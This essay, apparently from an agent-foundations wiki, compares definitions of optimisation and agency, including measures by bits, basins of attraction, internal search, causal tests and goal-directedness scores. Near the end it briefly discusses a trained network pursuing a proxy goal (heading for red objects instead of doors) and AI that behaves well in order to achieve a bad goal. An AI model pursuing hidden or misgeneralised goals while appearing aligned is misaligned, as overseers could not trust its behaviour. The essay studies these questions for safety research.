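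Filan's second example, his own liver, is meant to get around the prediction test. A liver is complicated and hard to describe. If his were missing or behaved very differently, he would be dead and earning nothing, so his bank balance would be much lower. He also found it hard to imagine anything his liver could do, given how the rest of his body works, that would make him much richer. His liver therefore does extremely well at raising his bank balance compared with a random alternative, but it still seems wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

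The liver is a serious problem for the bit count because nothing in the formula favours digestion over money as the liver's goal. The problem seems less serious for the prediction test, because knowing that a liver removes toxins helps us predict what it will do after its owner drinks wine, while knowing about the owner's bank account adds very little. One reader suggested on similar grounds that the liver is better described as optimising health. This avoids the absurd goal of making money but still treats the liver as an optimiser. Filan would rather just say that it detoxifies substances, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

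Another reader proposed using the comparison to show only that a system is the product of something that optimised for the quantity. This would be true of the cap, whose designer wanted to keep water in bottles. Filan replied that by this standard the Earth's crust might be the product of something that optimised for the number of Holiday Inns.

He concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, though he didn't have one to offer. He counts gradient ascent, a standard procedure for adjusting a program's settings, as optimisation because he can see that each step improves the score a little. He also had a practical reason, which is that people need to know whether a program might be a dangerous optimiser before they run it, and a definition that requires watching what it does can't be applied until afterwards. Flint's definition instead depends on whether the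 system recovers from disturbance.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan added a case where the definition fails in the opposite direction. He imagines playing Go, thinking hard about each move and playing well. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win. If Shin would win 99% of the time, Filan's victory counts as about 0.01 bits of optimisation, although he is plainly optimising his moves to win.

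A commenter replied that if Filan's goal was for his side to win by any means, he fell short by not letting Shin play, but if his goal was to win by himself, he may have done very well. This defends the measure by adjusting the goal to fit the case. The commenter recognised the problem that we could then describe anyone as optimising for exactly what they did, and proposed allowing only simple goals. They admitted that this still goes wrong when an agent is mistaken about the world, as Filan is here.

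### Utilities instead of rankings

A ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another, so it can produce odd scores. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

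This example comes from one of two 2023 essays on the problem. In the first, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott looks for a measure based on utilities. This is difficult because utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit. If you add 3 to all of someone's utilities or multiply them all by 5, the new numbers describe the same choices, so a good measure should stay the same too. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for counting rare outcomes, since he wanted to compare minds with different utility functions.

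MacDermott's essay tries subtracting the utility of the worst possible outcome from every utility. The score is then minus the logarithm, as before, of the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling the utilities no longer changes the score, but the worst outcome now affects it too much. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the best one accounts for 10/19 of the total, so achieving it is worth 0.93 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening changes the fraction to 1,010/3,019 and raises the score to 1.58 bits.

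*Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims that an imaginary bad outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but under the formula the score instead approaches the one from Yudkowsky's original ranking. The paper's objection is still right, because an outcome that never happens shouldn't affect the score. The formula also fails on the case that motivated it. It was meant to give the second best of three outcomes more credit when it is nearly as good as the best. But the worst outcome adds nothing to the total, so the best and second best together always make up all of it, and the second best always scores zero.

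John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) defines optimising a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. The code gives better states shorter descriptions, and each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. For example, if a system has three possible states with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, their ideal description lengths are about 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Choosing actions to minimise the expected description length is then the same as choosing them to maximise expected utility.

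The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't provide the measure MacDermott was looking for, because the bits are just units of utility. Multiplying the utilities by 10 doesn't change anyone's preferences, but moving from the worst state to the best then saves 20 bits instead of 2.

A sequel that August made the search more systematic. It listed six formal conditions that one might want a measure to satisfy:

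- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
- Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score for a mixture of two actions is the corresponding average of their scores.

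The sequel proved that a measure satisfies all six conditions only if it is expected utility with the zero set at the default and some rule for choosing the unit. One such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. The six conditions are therefore compatible, but they conflict with a seventh, informal condition that the measure be "interesting", meaning that it reveals something expected utility doesn't. Since "interesting" has no formal definition, the sequel called the theorem moderately strong evidence against finding such a measure, rather than a proof.

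Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the condition about averages. His proposal scores an action by the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would have achieved an equally good result. An action that changes many things for a small benefit gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough.

The other conditions aren't obviously right either. One reader compared getting a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The fifth condition scores the job higher if it pays more, even though the robbery may be harder to achieve. The reply was that we might want to credit only *useful* optimisation. This disagreement seems to me more basic than the mathematics, since some people want to measure how difficult a result was to achieve, others want to measure how good it was, and no formula can measure both.

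A commenter on MacDermott's essay thought that the search for utilities was a mistake from the start. Agents need utilities to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of a good outcome and a 60% chance of a better one. Natural selection generates mutations, and some of the organisms that carry them die, but it doesn't weigh gambles. If optimisation only means moving up an ordering, it requires only a ranking, and gambles are a problem for the theory of agents rather than for the definition of optimisation.

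### Whether the bits are in the system or the observer

Garrett Baker, another commenter, complained that the measure depends on what the observer knows. If you write an optimisation algorithm, you know where it will end up, so its success doesn't surprise you. It would be strange if the algorithm therefore stopped being an optimiser. Baker added that someone who knew everything would find no optimisers.

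The first reply was that the baseline is what you would expect if there were no optimiser, rather than what you actually expect, so learning how the optimiser works doesn't change it. Another reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. You think the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If you put the robot in and the room ends up tidy, the robot scores 11 bits, even if you know every line of its code. If you became more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy, the score would go up.

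Critics answered that only one thing happens, and that the other possibilities exist in somebody's mind. One response was that an experiment can replace these imagined possibilities. We could record what happens in a messy room with the robot, then set up the same room again and record what happens without it.

I think that is a good answer for robots. It shows that the score needn't reflect the observer's ignorance, and it gives two people a way to settle a disagreement about the score. But they must first agree on what to remove and what to leave. "Without the robot" could mean an empty room or one in which the owner does the tidying, and Filan's Go game shows how much the score can depend on this choice.

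The same problem arises when somebody imagines the baseline instead of running the experiment. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport and you can't predict which way they will turn at each junction. To calculate their optimisation power, you might imagine a driver who turns at random as the baseline. But you expected to reach the airport, because your friend was steering there. To build the baseline, you have to ignore your friend's purpose while keeping everything else you know about the roads and the car, so you must already have decided that your friend is the optimiser.

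Counting all conceivable outcomes equally gives absurd results, although it would avoid that choice. One commenter imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. Anything that ranked the first outcome highest would look like a very powerful optimiser simply because the laws of physics held. A baseline therefore has to include what would have happened anyway. For natural systems, that means deciding which regularities are part of the background and which are the optimiser's work. Even for a tree in a sealed block of soil and air, it is unclear whether the "no optimiser" case contains a dead tree, a different tree or no tree.

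## Optimisation as movement towards a target state despite disturbance

Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable an outcome was. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint instead defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a target set of states from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction containing that set. If something disturbs the system on the way, it keeps moving towards the same set.

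One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly adjusts x in whichever direction reduces (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next step starts to correct the error, and the program still reaches the same answer, though it may need more steps. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable in the same way.

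Flint's code doesn't work from every first guess, although he writes that any will do. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and a guess of 100 makes each correction so large that the estimates swing further and further away. This is consistent with the definition, because Flint accepts that every basin has an edge and says that a system pushed over it "dies".

### A worked example

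Suppose a quantity x moves towards 20 at a rate of 0.5 times its distance from 20:

dx/dt = −0.5(x − 20), so x(t) = 20 + (x(0) − 20)e<sup>−0.5t</sup>

If x can start anywhere between 0 and 40, the range of possible values shrinks like this:

| Time | x, from a start at 0 | x, from a start at 40 | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 32.1 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 27.4 | 14.7 |
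| 3 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 21.6 | 3.3 |

Starting from 40, x falls to about 25.7 by time 2.5. If a disturbance then pushes it up by 10, x is at 24.5 by time 5, compared with 21.6 without the push, and at 20.4 by time 10. The push delays x but doesn't change the value it approaches. If x had no tendency to move, the same push would leave it 10 higher permanently.

The temperature of a cup of tea cooling in a 20 °C room roughly follows this equation. So does the temperature of a room with a heater and an air conditioner that work harder the further it is from 20 °C. Although the equation is the same, most people would say that only the room with the heater and air conditioner is trying to stay at 20 °C.

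### Why Flint studies the whole system

Flint imagines builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back the next day. He treats the builders, the bricks and the half-built house as one physical system, and asks whether it tends towards states containing a finished house, without first identifying who or what is doing the optimising.

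His main reason is that the question often has no answer. Nobody can point to the part of a tree that optimises the rest. Natural selection isn't inside the sealed block making this tree grow. DNA is a better candidate, since small changes to it can disable a tree. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery. Flint concludes that a tree doesn't divide into an engine and an object of optimisation.

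He also wants to avoid studying only the passive part of a system. For the square-root program, he insists that the states are physical arrangements of the whole computer, not just values of x. Someone who looked only at x would miss the machinery that corrects it and most of the ways to break the program.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

One of the three ways Flint grades optimising systems is by robustness, the range of disturbances, in both kind and size, that a system can absorb. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom if its position or velocity is changed, but a barrier on the slope stops it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint sees a continuous scale from the ball alone to the ball with an intelligent robot, with no sharp line where optimisation begins.

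The robot also makes the system more fragile. One cut wire or one wrong bit in its memory might disable it, while few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Flint calls the system with the robot more robust because it overcomes many more obstacles, but he gives no rule for weighing that advantage against the new weaknesses.

Duality is how clearly we can separate the engine, which does the optimising, from the object it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality, and a tree has low duality. Flint suggests that highly dualistic systems tend to recover from disturbances to the object but not to the engine. A commenter objected that a well-designed AI might survive losing any one of its servers and would still be the engine. Flint agreed that duality is not a good test of whether a system contains something like an AI.

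Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change gives the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, or make it push the ball to the top of the valley. Generally, no microscopic change to a valley will make the ball roll to a new place. The tree is in between, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. Flint thinks retargetability may be close to what people mean by an agent.

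*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* formally defines two of these ideas. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. A pattern p is robust for a target P within a set of surroundings C if the grid eventually reaches a state in P whichever surroundings in C we put p into. For example, an "eater" absorbs small travelling patterns called gliders that run into it, and ends up alone on the grid. A pattern looks more like an optimiser if it is robust within a larger C or for a smaller P.

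The same paper calls a pattern retargetable if small changes to it produce patterns that are robust for other targets. For example, a "glider gun", which fires gliders, can be rotated to aim at any quarter of the board. The paper suggests it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer gets a new target whenever its input changes, so if its surroundings happen to change the input, it will miss its old target.

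### Billiards, a satellite and the universe

Flint denies that a billiard table with moving balls is an optimising system. If we reach in and move a ball, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so he finds no set of states that the table moves towards despite disturbance. But if a state includes the speeds of the balls as well as their positions, the states with every ball motionless are a tiny fraction of the total, and friction brings the table to one of them after any ordinary nudge.

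Flint counts the tree as an optimising system even though cutting off a branch changes its final shape, because it still becomes some full-grown tree. By the same reasoning, the billiard table should count, with "all balls at rest" as its target set. He could exclude it by ignoring speeds, but he discusses changes in velocity as disturbances to the ball in the valley.

The satellite is a better non-example, at least in an ideal orbit with no air resistance. A small push puts it into a slightly different orbit, and it stays there. Later in the essay, however, Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which is an attractor that forms a loop of states. This contradicts the earlier example, because an attractor draws in nearby states and an ideal orbit doesn't. A pendulum clock would have been a correct example. The mistake looks like a slip in one sentence, and it doesn't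 affect the definition.

Real satellites are harder to classify. Thin air slows a satellite in a low orbit until it falls, so if the target set is "wreckage on the ground", the satellite resembles a ball rolling into a valley. If we add thrusters that correct its course, the satellite holds its orbit, and air resistance becomes the disturbance. One reader concluded that whether something counts as an optimising system can depend on where we draw the system's boundary and which target we choose.

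According to the second law of thermodynamics, the universe as a whole is moving towards maximum disorder. Flint says it is still not an optimising system, or is an extremely weak one, because nearly all its possible states are already close to maximum disorder, which makes the target set almost as big as the basin.

### Flint's answers on the bottle cap and the liver

In Filan's bottle cap example, Flint takes the basin to be all the states with the water inside the bottle. The target set is the same, so the system doesn't move from a larger set of states into a smaller one. If a water molecule gets out, the cap doesn't bring it back.

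The cap's failure to bring water back is the stronger argument, because even if someone widened the basin to include water outside the bottle, an ordinary cap would still fail. A one-way cap that let molecules in but not out would gradually collect stray water from a sealed room, so it would count as optimising. Flint's answer succeeds for Filan's case, but the cap may still count in a less interesting way if it is springy, because it would return to its original shape after a squeeze.

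Flint counts a person and the economy together as an optimising system that tends towards a high bank balance for that person. The person's liver is one of many parts that this system needs, but Flint declines to say whether the liver itself optimises the balance. He argues that asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

This avoids the absurd conclusion, but Filan replied that his question did have an answer. He now thought it fairly clear that a liver is an optimiser, since it does its jobs reliably and helps to keep the body stable, but that it isn't an optimiser of income. Flint seems to give up on the question too early, because his own method could support Filan's answer. We could draw the boundary around the liver and its blood supply, disturb quantities inside it, and see which of them recover. Blood chemistry might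 recover, but the bank balance is outside the boundary.

Parts also matter in practice because people may need to know what to switch off. One commenter proposed that an object "solves" a task if adding it to its surroundings turns them into an optimising system for that task. The robot in the valley fits this definition, but unfortunately so does a donated liver, which would "solve" the task of making money by letting a dying patient earn again.

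### What "smaller" means

The target set has to be small relative to the basin, but Flint doesn't say how to measure either. For the variable that moves towards 20, we can compare lengths, and the target set's 3.3 is about a twelfth of the basin's 40. The comparison is harder in other cases, such as a program that keeps setting a variable to zero. An 8-bit variable has 256 possible starting values, and a 64-bit variable has about 18 quintillion. The 64-bit program is therefore a vastly stronger optimiser by the ratio of starting states to target states, although its job is no harder.

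How much optimisation we find in the universe also depends on whether we count microstates or macrostates. A microstate gives the exact condition of every particle, while a macrostate gives only coarse facts such as temperature and pressure. Flint counts microstates, and nearly all of them belong to a uniform gas, so Flint finds hardly any optimisation. But a uniform gas is only one macrostate among many, so someone who counted macrostates would find a great deal.

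Counting microstates is also a problem for ordinary examples. In classical physics, two different exact states of an isolated system never turn into the same state. When balls from different parts of the slope reach the bottom, their different journeys leave slightly different patterns of heat in the ground and air. The target set is smaller only if our description leaves out this heat. A commenter objected on similar grounds that no closed physical system fits the definition, even one containing a growing mushroom.

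Flint partly anticipated this. A tree sealed in its block will eventually run out of energy, die and decay, so he suggests either assuming an outside source of power or considering only what happens up to some fixed time. Dovetail considers a related difficulty with ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over the state space, and concludes that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory. These replies deal with the decay, but we still have to decide which features of the system to describe.

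Formal definitions haven't settled the matter. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* considers counting states, counting live cells and using the length of the shortest description, but doesn't choose between them. By its criterion, every finite pattern would also trivially count as an optimising system, because any finite pattern is unaffected by a few stray cells that die out by themselves.

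### Optimisers that answer in one step

Some programs find the best answer without moving towards it. To find the lowest point of (x − 3)², a program can work out that the slope is 2(x − 3), set this equal to zero and print 3. That is surely optimisation in the ordinary sense. But the program has no estimate that improves over time, and if someone changes the printed answer afterwards, the program won't correct it.

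One commenter's biggest objection was that it seemed strange for a definition of optimisation to need a before and an after, since an optimisation problem is to find the x that gives the lowest value and doesn't involve time. A possible reply is that the computer solving the problem still starts in one physical state and ends in another. But it may not recover from disturbance, and Flint cares most about that recovery. We could add a user who checks the answer and runs the program again, but then the user provides the recovery.

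The objection seems right to me as a point about the word, but it does less damage to Flint's project, which is about physical processes that get back on course. It does limit what we can learn about algorithms from the definition. The same commenter pointed out that many algorithms repeatedly refine the answers to small subproblems and then combine the results in a single step. The parts that behave like optimising systems may then have targets that differ from the solution to the whole problem.

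Another difficulty is that some goals have no target state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible always prefers to go faster, so no set of states counts as reaching the goal. Commenters suggested replacing the target set with a utility function whose value tends to rise. Flint worried that this would bring back the problem that a ranking can be chosen to fit whatever happened, but he later thought a version might work if it also measured how tightly the system's movement is constrained.

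### Whether every attractor should count

A reviewer of the essay complained that Flint had described an attractor, which is a standard concept. The reviewer also called the clause about disturbance redundant, because a push that leaves a system in its basin of attraction can't change where the system is heading. Flint had already acknowledged the connection with attractors.

The reviewer is right about a single push, but some disturbances continue. If something keeps adding 1 to x per unit of time in the worked example, x settles at 22 instead of 20. Other disturbances change the rules themselves. Changing the rate from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, leaves both the target and the basin where they were. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) distinguishes "robustness", the ability to withstand changes in a system's parameters, from "resilience", the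 ability to reject noise. Flint uses "robustness" for both.

His optimising systems aren't quite the same as attractors either. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* defines an attractor as a region that a system can enter but not leave, with no smaller such region inside it. Trees die, so the full-grown states of a tree aren't an attractor in this sense, though they can be a target set if we only consider the tree up to a fixed time.

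The bigger worry is that the definition is too broad. A metal bar whose temperature evens out seems to qualify. Flint accepted that a galaxy with a large black hole pulling matter into its centre would also qualify, and conceded that he did not yet have a good definition of agency. The reviewer argued that such a broad concept puts pandemics, runaway global warming and AI in the same category, although they need very different solutions. On this view, the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in.

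Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, narrows the class differently, by interpreting a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, which a system can maintain only with a continuing flow of energy. The room with the heater and air conditioner still counts, but the ball does not, and neither does the cooling tea, which needs no power to stay at 20 °C. A candle flame would also seem to count, since it burns fuel and returns to its shape after a puff of air. *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires more than a flow of energy, and bases the most primitive goals on a system's tendency to keep itself in existence. It argues that even this falls short of agency in a strong sense.

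The energy requirement is still disputed. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied Lenia, a simulation similar to the Game of Life in which cells take any value from 0 to 1 and some patterns hold together as they move. They hid regions of the grid so that no information from those regions reached the surrounding cells. They ran four patterns in ten environments, starting each pattern in 360 directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to, and the fourth died when it met one.

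To find out why, Cool and colleagues hid small patches at each point on the patterns' bodies. The patterns made large turns only during long recoveries with a lot of distortion, which suggests that they were near the edge of their basins at the time. A pattern that recovered regained its shape but not necessarily its heading, which allowed it to avoid the hidden region. Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy, so Heylighen's restriction would exclude these patterns. Cool and colleagues propose to grade systems by the geometry of their basins instead, on a scale that would include the ball in a bowl. They tested only four patterns with one kind of disturbance, and leave open whether geometry alone is enough.

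Dovetail accepts that attractors are optimisers and says agents are the more interesting class. In *Optimization*, an optimising system is one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. If we rank values of x by how close they are to 20, and treat all values from 0 to 40 as equally likely by default, a system that starts at either end gains about 3.6 bits in five time units, or about 0.72 bits per time unit. Dovetail calls this rate "optimisation power", though Yudkowsky uses the term differently. Unlike Flint, Dovetail reserves "optimiser" for cases where we can attribute the optimisation to a particular region of the system.

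Dovetail wants a definition of optimisation because it thinks the danger of powerful AI comes from the ability to strongly optimise the environment. A definition that accepts attractors includes a rolling ball, so it can't identify that danger by itself. Dovetail also needs a measure of optimisation strength and an account of agents, and it hasn't settled on either. Altair, in *About this wiki*, describes the group's statements about agents and optimisation as opinion. *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an optimiser or an agent as an open question.

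Dovetail's ordering is "given", so somebody has to supply it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that this is unavoidable, because we need a further principle to rule out contrived goals, such as a rock's supposed goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds that the results of behavioural tests similarly depend on how the tester has formalised goals and agents.

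*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) separates the observer's choice from the physical facts. The observer picks a "good set" of acceptable states and, within it, a regulating set that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. For the variable x, the good set might be 15 to 25 and the regulating set 18 to 22. The equation doesn't determine which values of x are good, but anyone can check whether x stays between 18 and 22 once it gets there.

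## Optimisers as systems that search or act for a goal

Under Flint's definition, a ball rolling downhill is an optimiser, because the definition depends only on where a system goes. Other researchers think that whether something is an optimiser also depends on how it produces its results.

### Searching for options that score well

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through a set of options, such as plans or strategies, for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A route planner fits this definition because it has a rule for adding up travel times, applies it to many routes and keeps the fastest. A river takes a fairly direct course to the sea, but it doesn't fit the definition because it doesn't compare routes.

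A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, however reliably it keeps the water in, because it runs no such procedure. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to exclude it because they were asking whether a trained neural network is itself an optimiser. Training searches through possible settings of a network and keeps those that score well. The resulting network may itself search, or it may just follow rules of thumb that worked during training. Both kinds can get the same score, so a definition based on results would treat them alike.

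The difference matters when conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network to reach the door of a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. The network might learn to head for red things instead of doors. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects, it would then navigate skilfully to a red object. A bottle cap can also fail in unfamiliar surroundings, but it can't pursue a different goal.

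Filan also wanted a definition based on what happens inside a system. In a later review of his *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, he wrote that agency is "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He gave Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, at least half the credit for the bottle cap example.

Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is sufficient to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether it is either necessary or sufficient. They think that most organisms, including plants, only follow heuristics that evolution selected, while humans also search. A tree is therefore not an optimiser under their definition.

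### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski distinguished two activities that people call optimisation. Selection means evaluating many options and keeping the best. Only the final choice matters, so a bad candidate only wastes the time spent evaluating it. Control means acting on the world as events unfold, without being able to go back and try another option.

The route planner does selection, because it can consider a thousand routes before the drive starts. A thermostat does control, since it can't rerun the same morning with different heating and choose the best result.

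Control can be as effective as selection. If a bath is too cold, leaving the heater on until the water is warm enough works at least as well as any pattern of switching it on and off, so a search would find nothing better. Selection also usually relies on a model of the world, and the best plan according to a wrong model may achieve nothing.

Many systems both search and control. A chess program can't take back its moves, so *Selection vs Control* counts it as a controller, but it chooses each move by searching. A reader's comment, *I used to define "agent" as "both a searcher and a controller"*, suggests that humans control by repeatedly searching, while evolution searches by repeatedly controlling.

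Guided missiles are a harder case for Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires internal search. Demski suggests that a missile might track its target with a simple model of the world and use a formula to decide how to steer. He wasn't sure that real missiles work this way, but one that did would have a model and an objective without doing any search. The definition would exclude it, which seems a real drawback if the purpose is to identify dangerous systems. Demski also compares plants to very complex thermostats. Plants have no explicit target, but he considers them relatively agentic because they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments.

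### Whether it helps to talk about goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't require looking inside a system. We can predict what something will do from its construction and the laws of physics, which he calls the *physical stance*, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the *intentional stance*. Like Yudkowsky, Dennett thinks the intentional stance is justified when it helps us predict the system's behaviour.

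*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It begins with a falling stone, whose parabolic path Newtonian physics predicts directly. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path has that shape. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description.

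A device description specifies how a system responds to each input. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds of description are equally likely at the start, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)

M<sub>g</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all agent descriptions and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. M<sub>d</sub> is the same average for device descriptions.

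Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that they moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle could react only to its last move and the square in front of it. In the agent descriptions, it was trying to reach one of the balloons. The values below are the negative natural logarithms of M<sub>d</sub> and M<sub>g</sub>, so a lower value means a better fit.

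| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path is about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The inefficient path also looks like the work of an agent, because a simple reactive device would be unlikely to reach such an awkward place. Random movement fits both descriptions badly and favours the device by only about 12 to 1.

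In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Treating it as a device gave a score of 64.5, and treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal gave 92.1, where lower is better. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the triangle was classified as an agent. The classification of the same behaviour therefore depends heavily on which agents the observer includes.

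The answer also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If running time doesn't matter, we can rewrite any agent as a device by adding a program of fixed length that works out what the agent would do, so the agent description can never be simpler by more than the length of that program. If running time does matter, the comparison can favour agent descriptions too much, because the time needed for their planning isn't counted, and everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving agents a handicap in that case. They accept that the answer is subjective, which is why they call their definition relative.

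### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that a system with only one yes-or-no choice has too few possible behaviours for a goal to shorten its description. They also objected that comparing descriptions relies only on what a system actually did, so luck can be mistaken for purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but nobody thinks the rock is trying to.

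"Discovering Agents" roughly defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't meet the definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side of it. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns about the change will start choosing left. They also swap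 if the ice changes and the mouse slips 75% of the time.

The experimenter has to keep the change in place over many trials, so that the mouse has a chance to learn about it, and see what the mouse eventually does. Surprising the mouse in a single trial would show only that it didn't know about the change.

Further experiments can distinguish ends from means. An experimenter can break the link between the mouse's position and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

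Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. These include that the agents always choose optimally and break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can make the variables depend on each other in any way. Another assumption is violated when a robot and a human share a goal, and the procedure then mistakes them for one agent. The goals it identifies also depend on the choice of variables. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the procedure identifies the mouse's goal as its position.

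The definition includes some things that few people would call agents. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that the definition seems to include gradient descent, a common method of training neural networks, because it would choose different settings if those settings affected the score differently. The reply was that this follows from the definition but is far from the ordinary meaning of "agent". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses the same definition, calling it "functional agency", and distinguishes it from any claim about conscious experience.

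### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a score instead of the causal test's yes or no. For each level of success at a goal, it finds the most random behaviour that would succeed that often. It then picks the one that best predicts the system, and scores how much better that prediction is than guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes to it 80% of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 80%, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives an average of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids the cheese, because it is just as unlikely to do so by chance.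 The paper suggests that anyone who dislikes giving both mice the same score could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

A system always scores zero for goals it can't influence. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In an experiment with a simulated agent on a grid, the researchers enlarged the goal area, and the score of the best policy fell because success had become weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. When their algorithm instead searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, as if aiming for those squares in particular.

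The method requires running other policies in the same environment, so observing a system isn't enough. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to examine a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour. As AI systems become more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals, because behaving well may help a system achieve a bad goal. The paper also describes current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI as limited and often anecdotal.

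### What competence implies about the inside

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that we can infer something about a system's knowledge if it is competent enough. They consider an agent that is given goals of up to n steps and whose chance of achieving each one is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If δ is 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

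Somebody who sees only this agent's choices can work out how its environment responds to actions. They do this by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Whichever one the agent pursues is probably the easier to achieve, and enough choices like this pin down the probabilities. If an action has a true probability P of leading to a particular state, the error in the estimate is at most:

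√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.24 of the true value when n is 11, within 0.075 when n is 101 and within 0.024 when n is 1,001. For very rare events, the error can be large compared with the probability, so the agent doesn't need to know much about them.

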